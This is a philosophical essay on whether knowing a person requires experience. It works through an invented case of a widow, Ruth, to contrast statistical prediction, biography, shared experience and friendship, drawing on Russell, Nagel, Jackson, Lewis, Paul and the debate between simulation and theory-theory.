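# Knowing a Person and Predicting a Person: Whether Knowledge of Someone Requires Experience

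## What is the difference between knowing a person and predicting one?

Knowing a person, the way people know their friends and neighbours, differs from knowing facts about that person. A newspaper reader may know many facts about the prime minister without knowing her. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has mostly dealt with knowledge of facts, and few philosophers asked what it is to know a person until the last few decades. The question is related to the older problem of other minds, which is how anyone can tell what someone else thinks or feels, and to psychological research on how accurately people judge one another.

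The question has become practical because statistical models can forecast some of what a person will do from records of what that person has written and bought. *Better than they know themselves* (2025) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asks what will happen when algorithms without consciousness "know us better than we know ourselves". A common reply is that such a system only predicts us, whereas a friend knows us. If so, the friend has something the system lacks, and philosophers disagree about what that is and whether having it requires conscious experience.

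### Ruth and the house

In an invented case, Ruth's husband died in the spring, and she is deciding whether to sell the house where they raised their children. Four parties have some claim to know her, though someone else would have to make that claim for one of them.

A software company has built a statistical model from ten years of Ruth's messages and purchases. The model gives a probability of 0.9 that she will refuse to sell. If it is well calibrated, about ninety of every hundred cases to which it assigns 0.9 will turn out as predicted, so a sale would not by itself show that the figure was mistaken. The model draws on a longer and more exact record than any person could remember, but it has never talked with her. Its prediction also doesn't explain why she would refuse. She may love the garden, expect prices to rise, or be unable to face clearing her husband's desk, and the data could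 fit any of these reasons.

That gap matters when circumstances change, and nearly all the data come from before her husband died. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives a similar limit for artificial agents. Their past behaviour allows only a range of predictions about what they will do in a new environment, because different internal models of the world can produce the same past behaviour. The result applies to agents that can be represented by a well-defined set of causal mechanisms. People may not be agents of this kind, but the same concern applies to predicting them.

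A biographer has spent four years studying Ruth's public career. She has read Ruth's letters, interviewed her colleagues, and learned what Ruth and her spouse paid for their house and what they quarrelled about when they bought it. The biographer can predict what Ruth will do and give reasons. She has never met Ruth or written to her, and she has never lost a spouse.

Ruth's brother lost his wife six years ago and remembers the first months well. But he and Ruth have exchanged little more than birthday cards for twenty years. Much of what he believes about her is therefore out of date, and he may be too quick to assume that her grief resembles his.

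The friend has had supper with Ruth most weeks since they were both in their thirties. Ruth talks to her about the house, and the friend responds or talks about her own troubles. The friend has never married. She may well predict Ruth less accurately than the model does. But if asked which of the four knows Ruth, most people would probably name the friend.

### Four kinds of knowledge

*Predictive knowledge* is the ability to say accurately, by any method, what a person will do, choose or report. The friend and the biographer make predictions too, as machines do. The word "knowledge" applies a little loosely to the model. *Objectual knowledge* (Katalin Farkas, 2019) summarises the usual account, on which knowing a fact requires at least possessing a truth by more than accident, and possessing a truth means having a mental attitude towards it. Anyone who doubts that the model has mental attitudes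 can read "predictive knowledge" as accuracy that isn't due to luck.

Predictive knowledge can be subtle. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act on a user's behalf, distinguishes remembering facts about a user from capturing what it calls interpretation, the way a particular person turns facts and experiences into judgments and decisions. A system that captured Ruth's interpretation would model how she weighs a garden against a heating bill. But its purpose would still be to make its actions match what Ruth would think or choose, including in situations it has no record of, and that is prediction in the sense just given.

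*Propositional knowledge* is knowledge that something is the case, such as that Ruth bought the house in 1984. People can state it and pass it on, and the biographer has more of it than anyone. It doesn't guarantee good forecasts, since a biographer might know ten thousand facts about Ruth and still be surprised by her every week. The model might forecast her well even though nobody could extract a single informative sentence about her from it.

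The other two kinds fall under *subjective knowledge*, an umbrella term for knowledge that supposedly needs a knower who has experiences. (The term also takes in Ruth's knowledge of herself.)

*Knowing what it is like* to have an experience is knowing how it feels to the person who has it. The brother seems to know what it is like to lose a spouse, but it is less clear whether the friend does. Yuri Cath, in *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024), traces much of the debate to two plausible claims that are in tension. One is that nobody has this knowledge without having had the corresponding experience, which would mean the friend lacks it. The other is that having it means knowing an answer to the question "what is it like?", which Ruth could give her friend in conversation or a good novel might supply. Andrew Lee, in *Knowing What It's Like* (2023), argues that the knowledge comes in degrees, from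 more exact to more approximate. If so, the brother may know only approximately what Ruth is going through, since his wife may have died after a long illness and Ruth's husband in an afternoon. The friend, who has buried both her parents, may have a rougher approximation still.

*Interpersonal knowledge* is knowing someone personally, as opposed to knowing facts about them. Some evidence that it is a separate kind of knowledge comes from language. French has *savoir* for facts and *connaître* for people and places; German has *wissen* and *kennen*. English uses one verb for both, but Matthew Benton, in *Epistemology Personalized* (2017), points out that the two uses can't always be combined. One can say that Hannah knows that penguins waddle and that Ted knows John, but not "Hannah knows that penguins waddle, and Ted, John". Benton treats such tests as suggestive only, since some combinations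 do work ("Walter knows London, and its people"). He puts more weight on a difference between knowing a person and knowing who a person is, which appears when one name replaces another. If Ruth secretly writes an anonymous newspaper column, her friend knows the columnist personally, even though the friend would deny it. But a stranger who knows who Ruth is doesn't thereby know who the columnist is.

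However, Farkas notes that Russian, like English, uses one verb for knowing people and knowing facts, and that the French word for knowledge in general comes from *connaître*. The grammar supports a distinction between two relations, but it doesn't establish that both are kinds of knowledge. Farkas thinks that what makes knowing a person more than knowing facts also means it isn't knowledge as epistemologists understand it.

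Benton gives a clearer reason to treat interpersonal knowledge as a separate kind of knowledge. He imagines a biographer who has learnt more truths about a man than the man himself knew. If they never met, she still doesn't know him personally, and she would agree that she lacks something. Benton distinguishes three degrees of involvement with a person: having only learnt about them from other sources, having perceived them, and having dealt with them as a "you". He reserves interpersonal knowledge for people who have dealt with each other in this last way.

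### Russell's distinction

A reader asked the AskPhilosophers website whether memorising a celebrity's biography could count as knowing the celebrity. Allen Stairs (2016) answered that most people would say no, because knowing someone generally means having met them. He used Bertrand Russell's terms to say that the biography's reader has knowledge by description but not knowledge by acquaintance. This use of the terms is natural, but it differs from Russell's own.

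Russell's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of his *Problems of Philosophy* (1912), defines acquaintance as direct awareness of a thing, without inference or reliance on knowledge of truths about it. Someone looking at a table is acquainted with the brown patch in her visual field and the hardness under her hand, which Russell calls sense-data. She knows the table itself only by description, as the physical object that causes those sense-data. Knowing a thing by description means knowing that exactly one thing fits a certain phrase. Russell thinks people are also acquainted with what they remember, with their own thoughts and feelings, with general ideas such as whiteness, and probably with themselves. He does not think they are acquainted with physical objects or other people's minds.

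So in Russell's sense of the word, no one is acquainted with a friend. His example is Bismarck, who could have made judgments about himself directly. A man who knew Bismarck experienced certain sights and sounds, which he connected with Bismarck's body, and he knew Bismarck's mind only as the mind that went with them. A later historian knows Bismarck under some such phrase as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire". Both know him by description, though Russell allows that the man who knew him was closer to acquaintance than the historian, and as close as anyone can come with another person.

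In Ruth's case, Russell's definition of acquaintance draws the important line in the wrong place. It puts Ruth and her grief on one side and both her friend and the biographer on the other, where the friend differs from the biographer only in being less far removed from Ruth. As Farkas remarks, knowing one's best friend is certainly not acquaintance by this definition.

Farkas argues that seeing someone isn't enough to know them, so it doesn't help to loosen the definition and say that people are acquainted with whatever they see. She can see the person at the next table in the café, but she doesn't know her. Equating acquaintance with knowing who someone is, as she thinks Russell sometimes does, doesn't help either. She knows who Maryam Mirzakhani was, a mathematician and winner of the Fields Medal, but she didn't know her. Benton's later paper, *The Epistemology of Interpersonal Relations*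 (2025), traces the problem to the Bismarck example itself, which fails to distinguish knowing a man from being familiar with how he looks and sounds.

Another claim in Russell's chapter bears more directly on Ruth. He says that without acquaintance with the contents of our own minds, we could not imagine the minds of others, and so could never know that others have minds. If he is right, knowing people requires experience, even though we never have direct contact with their experiences.

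### What "requires experience" can mean

People who say that knowing a person requires experience may mean any of three things. The knower might need to be conscious, which means having experiences of some kind. The knower might need to have had an experience like the other person's, as when a widow says that nobody who hasn't been through it understands. Or the knower might need experience *of the person*, which means having dealt with that person. Adding a fifth party to the case helps here: a chatbot with a memory, which Ruth has talked to most evenings since the funeral.

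| | Is conscious | Has had an experience like Ruth's | Has had dealings with Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | Few would say so | No | No |
| Biographer | Yes | No | No |
| Brother | Yes | Yes, roughly | Mostly long ago |
| Friend | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot with memory | Disputed | No | Exchanges, at least |

The argument that machines don't know people has this form, with E standing for whichever kind of experience the arguer has in mind:

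1. Knowing a person requires E.
2. Machines lack E.
3. So machines do not know persons.

The argument is valid only if E means the same thing in both premises, and it is easy to change the meaning without noticing. Someone may defend premise 1 by contrasting the friend with the biographer, who differ in their dealings with Ruth, and then defend premise 2 by saying that machines feel nothing. The first defense is about dealings and the second is about consciousness, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The meaning of "know" matters too. If it means propositional knowledge, premise 1 is hard to believe when E is similar experience or personal dealings, since the biographer knows plenty about Ruth without either. The argument is stronger if its conclusion is about interpersonal knowledge, or knowing what it is like to be Ruth. Even then, the conclusion is weaker than the claim that machines *only*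 predict, because a machine might lack interpersonal knowledge and still know facts.

If E is dealings with the person, premise 2 is true of the statistical model and, on a loose reading, false of the chatbot, which has answered Ruth hundreds of times and whose answers have depended on what she wrote the week before. On a stricter reading, taken from Benton, the dealings that matter are ones in which each party treats the other as a subject, offering some of its own "thoughts, words, attitudes, or emotions" and attending to what comes back. The chatbot produces words, but whether they are its own in the required sense, and whether it treats Ruth as anything, are questions about whether it has a mind. Counting conversations therefore can't settle premise 2 on this reading. In his later paper, Benton describes someone who has corresponded online for weeks and begins to suspect that the other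 party is a bot, though the messages would look the same either way. He stipulates that the bot isn't a person, and he thinks the human should then suspend judgment about whether there is anybody there whom they know.

If E is having had an experience like Ruth's, premise 2 looks secure, since the chatbot has never had a husband to lose. But premise 1 now excludes the friend, whom the argument was supposed to favour. A defender of premise 1 can relax the requirement to having had some serious loss, in the spirit of Lee's degrees, which lets the friend back in. Premise 2 then depends on the chatbot never having felt a loss of any kind, which may not be true.

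That leaves consciousness, where premise 2 is exactly as uncertain as whether any machine is conscious. Ruth's case offers little help with premise 1 either. The biographer, the brother and the friend are all conscious, so comparing them can't show whether knowing Ruth depends on consciousness. We would need an example of something that knows people but feels nothing, or a reason to think there couldn't be one.

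## Can facts about behaviour tell you what it is like to be someone?

Two well-known arguments in the philosophy of mind give a reason to think that a knower has to be conscious. Both are meant to show that some knowledge about people can't be gained from facts about their bodies and behaviour alone, however many of those facts one has. The arguments were made about physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, and not about forecasting. But if either argument works, it seems to apply with even more force to a model that has only ten years of Ruth's messages and purchases.

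### Nagel's bat

In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Thomas Nagel (1974) defines a creature as having conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like *for the creature* to be that creature. He picks bats because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, yet their main sense is unlike any of ours. Most bats find their way by shrieking and detecting the echoes, from which they can tell an object's distance, size, shape, motion and texture. A person can try to imagine having webbed arms and bad eyesight and spending the day upside down in an attic. In Nagel's view, that tells her only what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

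His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There is something it is like to be a bat.
2. To understand what it is like, one must be able to take up the bat's point of view, at least roughly.
3. Only a creature sufficiently like a bat can do that.
4. Facts about a bat's physiology and behaviour don't have this restriction. Creatures with very different senses can all understand them, just as a Martian might learn more about the human brain than we ever will.
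5. So one could understand all the facts about a bat's physiology and behaviour without understanding what it is like to be a bat.

Nagel doesn't conclude that physicalism is false. He thinks that nobody yet has any conception of how it could be true.

Nagel thinks one person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough, so other people may be able to understand Ruth's grief. He uses "point of view" to mean a type that many individuals can share. Similarity is a matter of degree, and he places other people and other species on a single continuum. Even between people, he adds, understanding is only partial. His example of a wide gap between humans is a person deaf and blind from birth, whose experience is inaccessible to Nagel, as Nagel's presumably is to him.

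The Martian in step 4 at least has a point of view of its own to start from. Ruth's statistical model, on most people's view, has none, so by step 3 it couldn't begin. Nor would it help if the model acted more like a person. Nagel argues that one could describe a robot's behaviour and internal workings in the same terms as a person's even if the robot felt nothing, so no such description can be a full account of experience. (He concedes in a note that perhaps nothing could behave like a person without having experiences. If so, we couldn't find that out just by thinking about the concept of experience.)

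Nagel still allows outsiders to know a good deal about another's experience. We can ascribe general kinds of experience to bats, such as pain, fear and hunger, from their structure and behaviour. The model could do the same for Ruth by correctly classifying her messages since the spring as those of someone grieving. Nagel also proposes an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that beings unable to have them could understand. He expects it to work best for the structure of an experience and to leave something out. In Ruth's case, the description might include that her grief comes on at about six, when her husband used to get home, that company dulls it, and that it is worst on waking. A reader who had never felt anything could understand and use that description, and so would be missing only part of her inner life.

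### Fred and Mary

Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) makes a related point with two stories. The famous one is about Mary, but the first, about Fred, is closer to the question about prediction. Fred has better colour vision than anyone on record. He sorts ripe tomatoes into two piles, and if someone shuffles them while he is blindfolded, he later sorts them into the same piles again. He says he sees two colours where everyone else sees one, and that they are as different as yellow and blue. Scientists find that his eyes do separate two groups of wavelengths in the red part of the spectrum. Suppose they go on to learn everything about his body, his behaviour and his dispositions to behave. They could then predict which pile any tomato would go into, but they still wouldn't know what the extra colour looks like. Jackson thinks that if surgeons could give people eyes like Fred's,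 people would be very eager to find out.

Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about what goes on when people see tomatoes or the sky, including how light on the retina leads, by way of the nervous system, to somebody's saying "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees something red. In a short reply to critics, *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), Jackson sets out the argument like this:

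1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. When she gets out, she learns something new about them, so what she knew before was incomplete.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical story leaves out.

The words "about other people" are essential. When Mary sees her first tomato, she realises how poor her idea of other people's mental lives has been, because their experiences had a feature that was obvious to them and hidden from her. This is the difficulty for the physicalist. Everyone can agree that she also learns something about her own experience of red, since she had none before her release. Jackson adds that the argument doesn't depend on Mary's powers of imagination or logic. He claims that she doesn't *know* what seeing red is like, and that she couldn't work it out from the physical facts she has.

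Any behavioural predictor starts with much less information than Mary. She has a completed neuroscience, whereas the company's model has Ruth's messages and receipts, and nothing about what happens in her brain when she walks past her husband's desk. This makes the case against the predictor easier to argue than Jackson's case against physicalism. Jackson has to suppose that Mary knows every physical fact, which is hard to picture, because his conclusion is about what all the physical facts together leave out. To show that the model doesn't know what Ruth's grief is like, we need only claim that *these records* don't reveal it, and a physicalist can agree. Cath suggests that for most purposes we could replace Jackson's Mary with the philosopher L. A. Paul's "ordinary Mary", who knows no more than a normal amount about brains and colour vision but would still find out what red is like when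 she left the room.

Mary's ignorance needn't make her any worse at prediction. From inside the room she could work out that a certain person, shown a certain tomato, would call it red. In 1982 Jackson also defended a stronger possibility, that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, have no effect on anything physical. On that view Ruth's brain produces both the ache and the refusal to sign the contract, and the ache doesn't cause the refusal. Knowing about the ache could still help someone predict the refusal, just as, in Jackson's comparison, one newspaper's report can be good evidence of what another has printed although neither report caused the other. But someone with other evidence of what Ruth's brain was doing could predict the refusal without knowing about the ache. Few philosophers accept this view of qualia, but even without it, the cases of Fred and Mary show that accurate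 prediction doesn't prove that the predictor knows how anything feels.

### What Mary gains

Most people who reject Jackson's conclusion still accept that something changes for Mary when she sees red. They deny that she learns a new truth, a claim that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists as a separate step in the reasoning. They explain what she gains in different ways, and these explanations imply different things about what a predictor is missing.

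David Lewis thought that someone who has a new kind of experience gains abilities. His example in the *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) is tasting Vegemite, the yeast spread. No amount of physics or physiology will teach someone what it tastes like, but Lewis denies that the lessons omit some special information. He thinks that knowing the taste is being able to recognise it, imagine it, and predict one's own behaviour by imagining it. For example, someone who knows what Vegemite tastes like can easily say whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis credits this view to Laurence Nemirow, who identified the knowledge with the ability to imagine the experience. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising.

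Lewis explains the idea by imagining a machine with two parts. One is a data bank, which stores the information it is given, draws inferences from it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown and compares later patterns with the template. A machine with both parts need not be able to make a template from a description alone. If it has a full description of a pattern it has never been shown, it lacks an ability rather than information. Lewis suggests that we may be rather like this machine.

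If he is right, no fact about Ruth is out of the statistical model's reach merely because the model has never felt anything. It lacks many facts about her, but only in the way a badly informed person does. It also lacks certain skills. One of those on Lewis's 1983 list is a method of prediction, but the model has a substitute for it, since till receipts also show who buys Vegemite again. Lewis was writing about predicting one's *own* behaviour, though. To use the method on Ruth, her friend would have to infer what Ruth would do in that state from what she herself would do. Whether people understand one another by simulation in this way is a separate question.

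Jackson's objection to Lewis is about knowledge of others. Suppose that Mary, while still in her room, heard a lecture on whether anyone can know what other minds are like. After seeing the tomato, she thinks she now knows more about other people's experiences. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. In the end she decides that she does know. Jackson argues that she must have been wavering about whether she had learnt a fact about other people, since her abilities stayed the same throughout.

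This is a good objection, but a defender of Lewis could reply that Mary may be wondering whether other people are in the state she can now imagine. That is a question of fact, but not obviously a new one. She already knew that their brains respond to tomatoes as hers now does, and the lecture has made her doubt whether that is enough. Jackson says that he has no proof that Mary gains factual knowledge. Another objection to Lewis is that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case, which would mean that Mary gains a fact along with her abilities. *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, a chapter in a companion to his work, discusses this objection and suggests that Lewis could answer it.

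Earl Conee (1994) replies that Mary gains acquaintance. She already had all the truths about red experiences but had never been directly aware of one. Conee compares this with getting to know a city, and Michael Tye later made a similar proposal. If they are right, the model could have every truth about Ruth's grief and still lack acquaintance with the feeling. But Farkas argues that both philosophers are too quick to treat acquaintance with a feeling as the same relation we have to people we know. As on Russell's account, Ruth's brother has been directly aware of his own grief but never of hers.

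A further reply, popular among physicalists, is that Mary learns an old fact under a new concept. A neighbour who knows that Ruth is a widow might later learn that the anonymous newspaper columnist, who is in fact Ruth, is a widow. Her new belief is about the same woman and the same bereavement. Similarly, Mary already knew that people looking at tomatoes are in a certain brain state, and she now has a second way of thinking about that state, which she could get only by being in it. Jackson denied that Mary's ignorance is like a failure to put two known facts together, since no amount of cleverness would cure it. Defenders of this reply can agree, because if the concept comes only with the experience, logic can't supply it, even if there is no extra fact to learn. On this view, the model could register the very state Ruth is in and still have no way of thinking of it as *that* feeling.

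By the late 1990s Jackson had given up his own argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argues that seeing red leaves a memory trace, which lets a person know afterwards what seeing red is like, and that this whole process has purely physical causes. He also holds that our opinions shouldn't go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. He concludes that what Mary learns can't go beyond the physical facts, and so the redness of red could in principle be deduced from enough physical information. To explain why that seems so wrong, he points out that we normally have to collect information about how things are related from many places. Someone landing in Chicago, for example, can't tell by looking at the sky whether the weather is typical for the time of year. He thinks sensory experience gives us this complicated sort of information all at once, so we mistake it for information about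 some simple additional quality.

This is little help to the company's model, because deducing something in principle from a full physical account is very different from deducing it from Ruth's receipts. But Jackson, the best-known defender of the claim that no amount of physical information would be enough, no longer believes it. He also says it was always a mistake to think that a person must have seen red to know what it is like, because a false memory trace would do. Lewis makes a similar exception for traces produced artificially. On this view, if a surgeon could give Ruth's friend a false memory of being widowed, she would know what it is like as well as the brother does. The widow's remark that nobody understands who hasn't been through it is therefore not strictly true, though in practice going through it is the only way most people acquire the trace.

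### From the grief to the griever

Suppose the model doesn't know what Ruth's grief is like, whichever account of Mary is correct. It is a further step to conclude that the model doesn't know *Ruth*. Many people would draw that conclusion, but neither Nagel nor Jackson argues for it.

A woman has been married for thirty years to a man blind from birth. She can see, and she doesn't know what his blindness is like for him. Closing her eyes only gives her the experience of a sighted person in the dark. But she knows that he hates anyone moving the kitchen chairs, that he goes quiet when he is hurt and talkative when he is frightened, and that he will claim not to mind about his birthday. He knows her just as well, though he doesn't know what seeing is like. If knowing someone required knowing what all the important parts of their experience are like, these two would not know each other, which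 is very hard to believe.

The wife does know what most of her husband's life is like, because she too has been tired, frightened, in love, and annoyed. The case therefore shows only that knowing someone doesn't require any *particular* experience, not even one that runs through the whole of that person's life. She might still be unable to know him if she had no idea what any of his experiences were like.

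Suppose a man in Lisbon lost his wife in the same week that Ruth lost her husband, after a marriage of the same length, and his grief feels exactly as hers does. Since a point of view in Nagel's sense is a type, he has taken up Ruth's as fully as another person can, at least as far as grief goes. But he has never heard of Ruth, so he doesn't know her. Someone then tells him that an English widow feels just as he does. He still doesn't know Ruth, even though he now knows something true and intimate about her that her friend of several decades may not know, and could write her a better letter of condolence than the friend could.

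The stranger would need to learn more about Ruth, but it isn't clear that more information of the same kind would be enough. In *The Lives of Others*, Farkas (2023) discusses the film of that name, in which an East German secret policeman listens in on a writer's most private conversations and comes to care about him. She thinks the policeman can hear joy and despair in the writer's voice through his equipment just as a friend in the room could. So he has experiences of his own and excellent evidence of the writer's, but the two never meet. Farkas thinks the policeman lacks a relationship with the writer, not knowledge of him. Eleonore Stump raises the same issue with a version of Mary who learns every fact about her mother before meeting her for the first time.

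Jackson also distinguishes knowing what someone's experiences are like from knowing what it is like to be that person. If we had Fred's eyes, we would know the quality of his colour experience, and so we would know more about him. But Jackson says we still wouldn't know what it is like to be Fred, because that includes knowing from the inside that it is *oneself* who is seeing, and we are not Fred. By this standard, only Ruth can know what it is like to be Ruth. Her friend can't know it either, so the complaint that a machine can never know what it is like to be Ruth distinguishes the machine from the friend only if the phrase is meant in a weaker sense.

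A more modest premise survives both the blind husband and the stranger: to know a person, one must know what at least *some* of the experiences that matter to her are like. The wife meets this condition, and so does Ruth's friend, who has been lonely and has lost people. The model, if it feels nothing, does not. The premise is plausible, but the arguments about bats and tomatoes give no support to it, because they are about knowledge of experiences and never say what it takes to know the one who has them. To test it we would need something like Nagel's robot, which behaves as a person does and experiences nothing, and we would have to imagine it living in Ruth's house for thirty years. Some people will say that it would know her by then. Others will say that it would have an extremely good file on her. I doubt that

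 either reaction is worth much as evidence, since people may be picturing a robot with feelings without meaning to.

### One's own future

The problem that Nagel and Jackson describe can also arise within one person's life. L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences are transformative in two ways. They teach a person something she couldn't have learnt without having them, and they change what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. Someone who has never had a child can't follow the usual advice for big decisions, which is to imagine each outcome and choose the one that seems better. She doesn't know what being a parent will be like for her, somewhat as Mary doesn't know what seeing colours is like for other people. She also may not want, as a parent, what she wants now.

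Ruth's bereavement fits this description. Suppose that she and her husband had agreed, a year before he died, that whichever of them survived would sell the house at once. She had no way to picture her state of mind as a widow, so on Lewis's account she lacked the ability to predict her own behaviour by imagining it. Her plan has the same weakness as the company's model, because both rest on what she was like before the spring. A survey of widows who sold their houses might have served her better, although Paul is wary of letting such figures replace a person's own view of her life.

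This is awkward for anyone who thinks that you don't know a person unless you know what their state is like. It would follow that Ruth, a year ago, didn't know the woman she was about to become. Some people would accept that, and the newly bereaved do sometimes say they don't recognise themselves. But it would be odd to say that Ruth knew nothing about that woman, who would have the same temper, the same debts and the same opinion of her brother.

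Amy Kind, a philosopher who works on imagination, thinks that arguments like Paul's underrate what imagination can do. She treats it as a skill that varies between people and improves with practice. A skilled imaginer starts from experiences she has had and adds, removes and alters parts until she has a fair idea of one she hasn't had. Nagel considered this method for bats and thought it would fail, because our own experience doesn't contain the right materials. But he noted that some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what that was like might get a rough idea of a bat's sonar. Kind claims only that skill can bridge some of these gaps, and two women who have eaten supper together for decades differ much less from each other than either does from a bat.

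Ruth's friend might start with the weeks after her own mother's funeral, take away the relief that a long illness was over, and add that the person she would normally have told about it was the one who had died. She may get it wrong, and she can't tell by imagining alone, because a vivid picture of someone else's grief can feel accurate when it isn't. But she can tell Ruth what she thinks it must be like and let Ruth correct her. Cath argues that people can in this way have partial knowledge of experiences they haven't had, including those of people with very different lives.

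If Kind and Cath are right, the friend doesn't need to have lost a husband, but she needs some experience to build on. A system that has never felt anything would have no such experience, though it might describe widowhood well enough for Ruth to say the description was exactly right.

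## Do people understand one another by drawing on their own experience?

When Ruth's friend starts from her own mother's funeral and changes the details until they fit Ruth, she is using her own mind as a guide to someone else's. Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether people can learn anything about each other this way, and psychologists have more recently measured how often it gives the right answer. If people can understand one another only by drawing on their own experiences, then something that has never had an experience can't understand anyone the way people do, however well it predicts them.

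### Understanding from within

The argument began over history. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey wrote in 1894 that we explain nature but understand mental life. *Verstehen*, the German for "understanding", now means grasping an action from the point of view of the person who did it. Dilthey thought that physicists see a falling stone from outside, so they can connect events only by finding laws. But a historian who has been frightened and tried to hide it can follow how fear led a soldier to joke about the food in his letter home. In his later work Dilthey stressed that she knows the soldier's mind only through something that expresses it, such as the letter, and that she relives what it expresses.

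The philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood applied a similar idea to reasoning. In *The Idea of History* (1946), he describes a historian reading an edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman law. She could translate every word and still not understand why the emperor issued it. To understand that, she has to picture the emperor's problem as he saw it, consider what he might have done about it, and see for herself why someone would choose this solution. She then goes through the emperor's own reasoning again, which Collingwood calls re-enactment. He thought she would be thinking the very same thought as the emperor, just as anyone who follows a proof in Euclid thinks what Euclid thought. But he denied that historians can re-enact the flow of sensation and feeling that went with it. On his view, Ruth's biographer could re-enact her reasons for buying the house in 1984, and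 understand the purchase, without feeling anything Ruth felt.

Carl Hempel had already given what became the standard reply to such views in *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942). He held that historians explain events as physicists do, by showing that general laws and the circumstances gave reason to expect them. He had no objection to historians imagining themselves in the place of the people they write about, as they often do, but he thought this only suggests hypotheses. For example, a historian who imagines being a general short of supplies may come to think that he attacked out of desperation. To find out whether he did, she needs evidence about him and about how people in his position behave, and her strong sense of having understood him is not part of that evidence. Hempel also thought that this kind of imagining was unnecessary, since a historian might be unable to imagine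 being a paranoid ruler and still explain what he did by principles of abnormal psychology.

Hempel's point applies to the friend too. If she imagines being Ruth and feels that she couldn't bear to empty her husband's desk, she has a guess about why Ruth won't sell, which she could check by offering to store the desk. However, William Dray objected in 1957 that general laws don't explain actions the way reasons do. Giving a person's reasons, he argued, shows that her action was the sensible thing to do as she saw it. A law that most widows in Ruth's circumstances keep the house for at least two years would make her refusal unsurprising, but it wouldn't show why refusing seemed right to her.

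### Theory-theory and simulation

Philosophers later took up much the same dispute about how ordinary people understand one another. Hempel's side became theory-theory, the view that we understand others by applying general beliefs about how minds work. In *Knowing and understanding other minds*, Naomi Eilan credits an early and explicit version to Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor, who published it in 1965. They compared judging what someone feels with a physicist's use of a cloud chamber. The physicist sees streaks and infers that charged particles made them, because her theory of particles explains the streaks. Similarly, the friend sees Ruth change the subject whenever anyone mentions estate agents, and infers a wish or a fear that would explain it.

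On this view, words such as "wish" and "fear" get their meaning from their place in a theory that explains and predicts behaviour, and the theory's success is evidence that wishes and fears exist. Most people use the theory without being able to state it, just as they use the grammar of their own language. Eilan points out that if we learn what "fear" means by applying it to others, we presumably apply it to ourselves in the same way, by inferring our own fear from what we observe. The account does not require the person using the theory to have had the experiences it describes.

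Robert Gordon and Jane Heal in 1986, and Alvin Goldman in 1989, argued that people often don't need such a theory because they can use simulation. An engineer can predict how a wing will behave by calculating from aerodynamics or by testing a model of the wing in a wind tunnel. Similarly, each of us can use our own mind as a model of someone else's.

Goldman's argument draws on an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the story they used, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a taxi to the airport for different flights and arrive half an hour after both were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked who was more upset, 96 per cent of people chose Mr Tees. Goldman thought it unlikely that nearly everyone had learnt a general law about near misses, and more likely that they imagined being each man and noticed which case felt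 worse.

Heal's argument is about reasoning. Suppose Ruth gets a letter from her solicitor about the house, and her friend wants to know what Ruth will conclude from it. The tax might matter, or the state of the roof, or a promise that Ruth made to her son. We have no theory that lists in advance which considerations bear on which conclusions. The friend's only practical method is to think about the house herself, starting from what Ruth knows. Heal later called this co-cognition. She limits the claim to cases where one thought gives a reason for another, so it doesn't cover the effect of sleeping tablets on Ruth's judgment. To predict that, the friend would need to know about the tablets.

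### Simulating Ruth's decision

Suppose a buyer has made an offer on the house, and the friend wants to know whether Ruth will accept it. A simulation would go like this:

1. The friend adopts Ruth's beliefs and wishes in pretence. She supposes that the heating costs more than her pension allows, that her husband planted the pear tree, and that she doesn't want to be a burden on her children.
2. She keeps her own views out. She expects house prices to fall next year, and she would hate Ruth to move away, but Ruth doesn't share the first view and may not have thought about the second.
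3. She lets her own decision-making work on the pretended beliefs and wishes as it would on real ones. It produces a decision, though only a pretended one, so she doesn't telephone the buyer.
4. She ascribes the result to Ruth and predicts that Ruth will turn the offer down.

The friend may still use general beliefs, especially at the first step, because she needs some way of working out what Ruth believes before she can pretend to believe it. Goldman himself came to defend a mixture of simulation and theory, and many philosophers now accept some mixture.

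Simulation most often goes wrong at the second step. If the friend's dread of losing her neighbour gets into the pretence, she will conclude that Ruth wants to stay, an error called projection. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom devised a puzzle that measures a simple form of it. A girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister moves the violin to a red container and rearranges the room. People then say how likely Vicki is to look first in each container. Anyone who gives the red one a substantial probability is letting their own knowledge affect their judgment of what Vicki thinks.

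But projection can also make people more accurate. Stephen Hoch found in 1987 that husbands and wives would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them about everything, because couples agree about a great deal. The friend's opinion may therefore be a good guide to what Ruth thinks of the heating bill, but it is a worse guide to what Ruth feels about the desk, where the two women's circumstances differ.

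Simulation can also go wrong at the third step, even if the friend keeps her own views out. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued this in 1992 from an experiment by Ellen Langer, who sold lottery tickets to office workers and then asked how much they would want to sell them back. People who had chosen their own ticket wanted more than eight dollars on average, while those who had been handed one wanted about two. Most people who hear about the experiment don't expect such a difference. Stich and Nichols reasoned that if people predicted one another by running their own decision-making, their predictions would include its oddities, so a wrong prediction looks more like the product of a mistaken theory.

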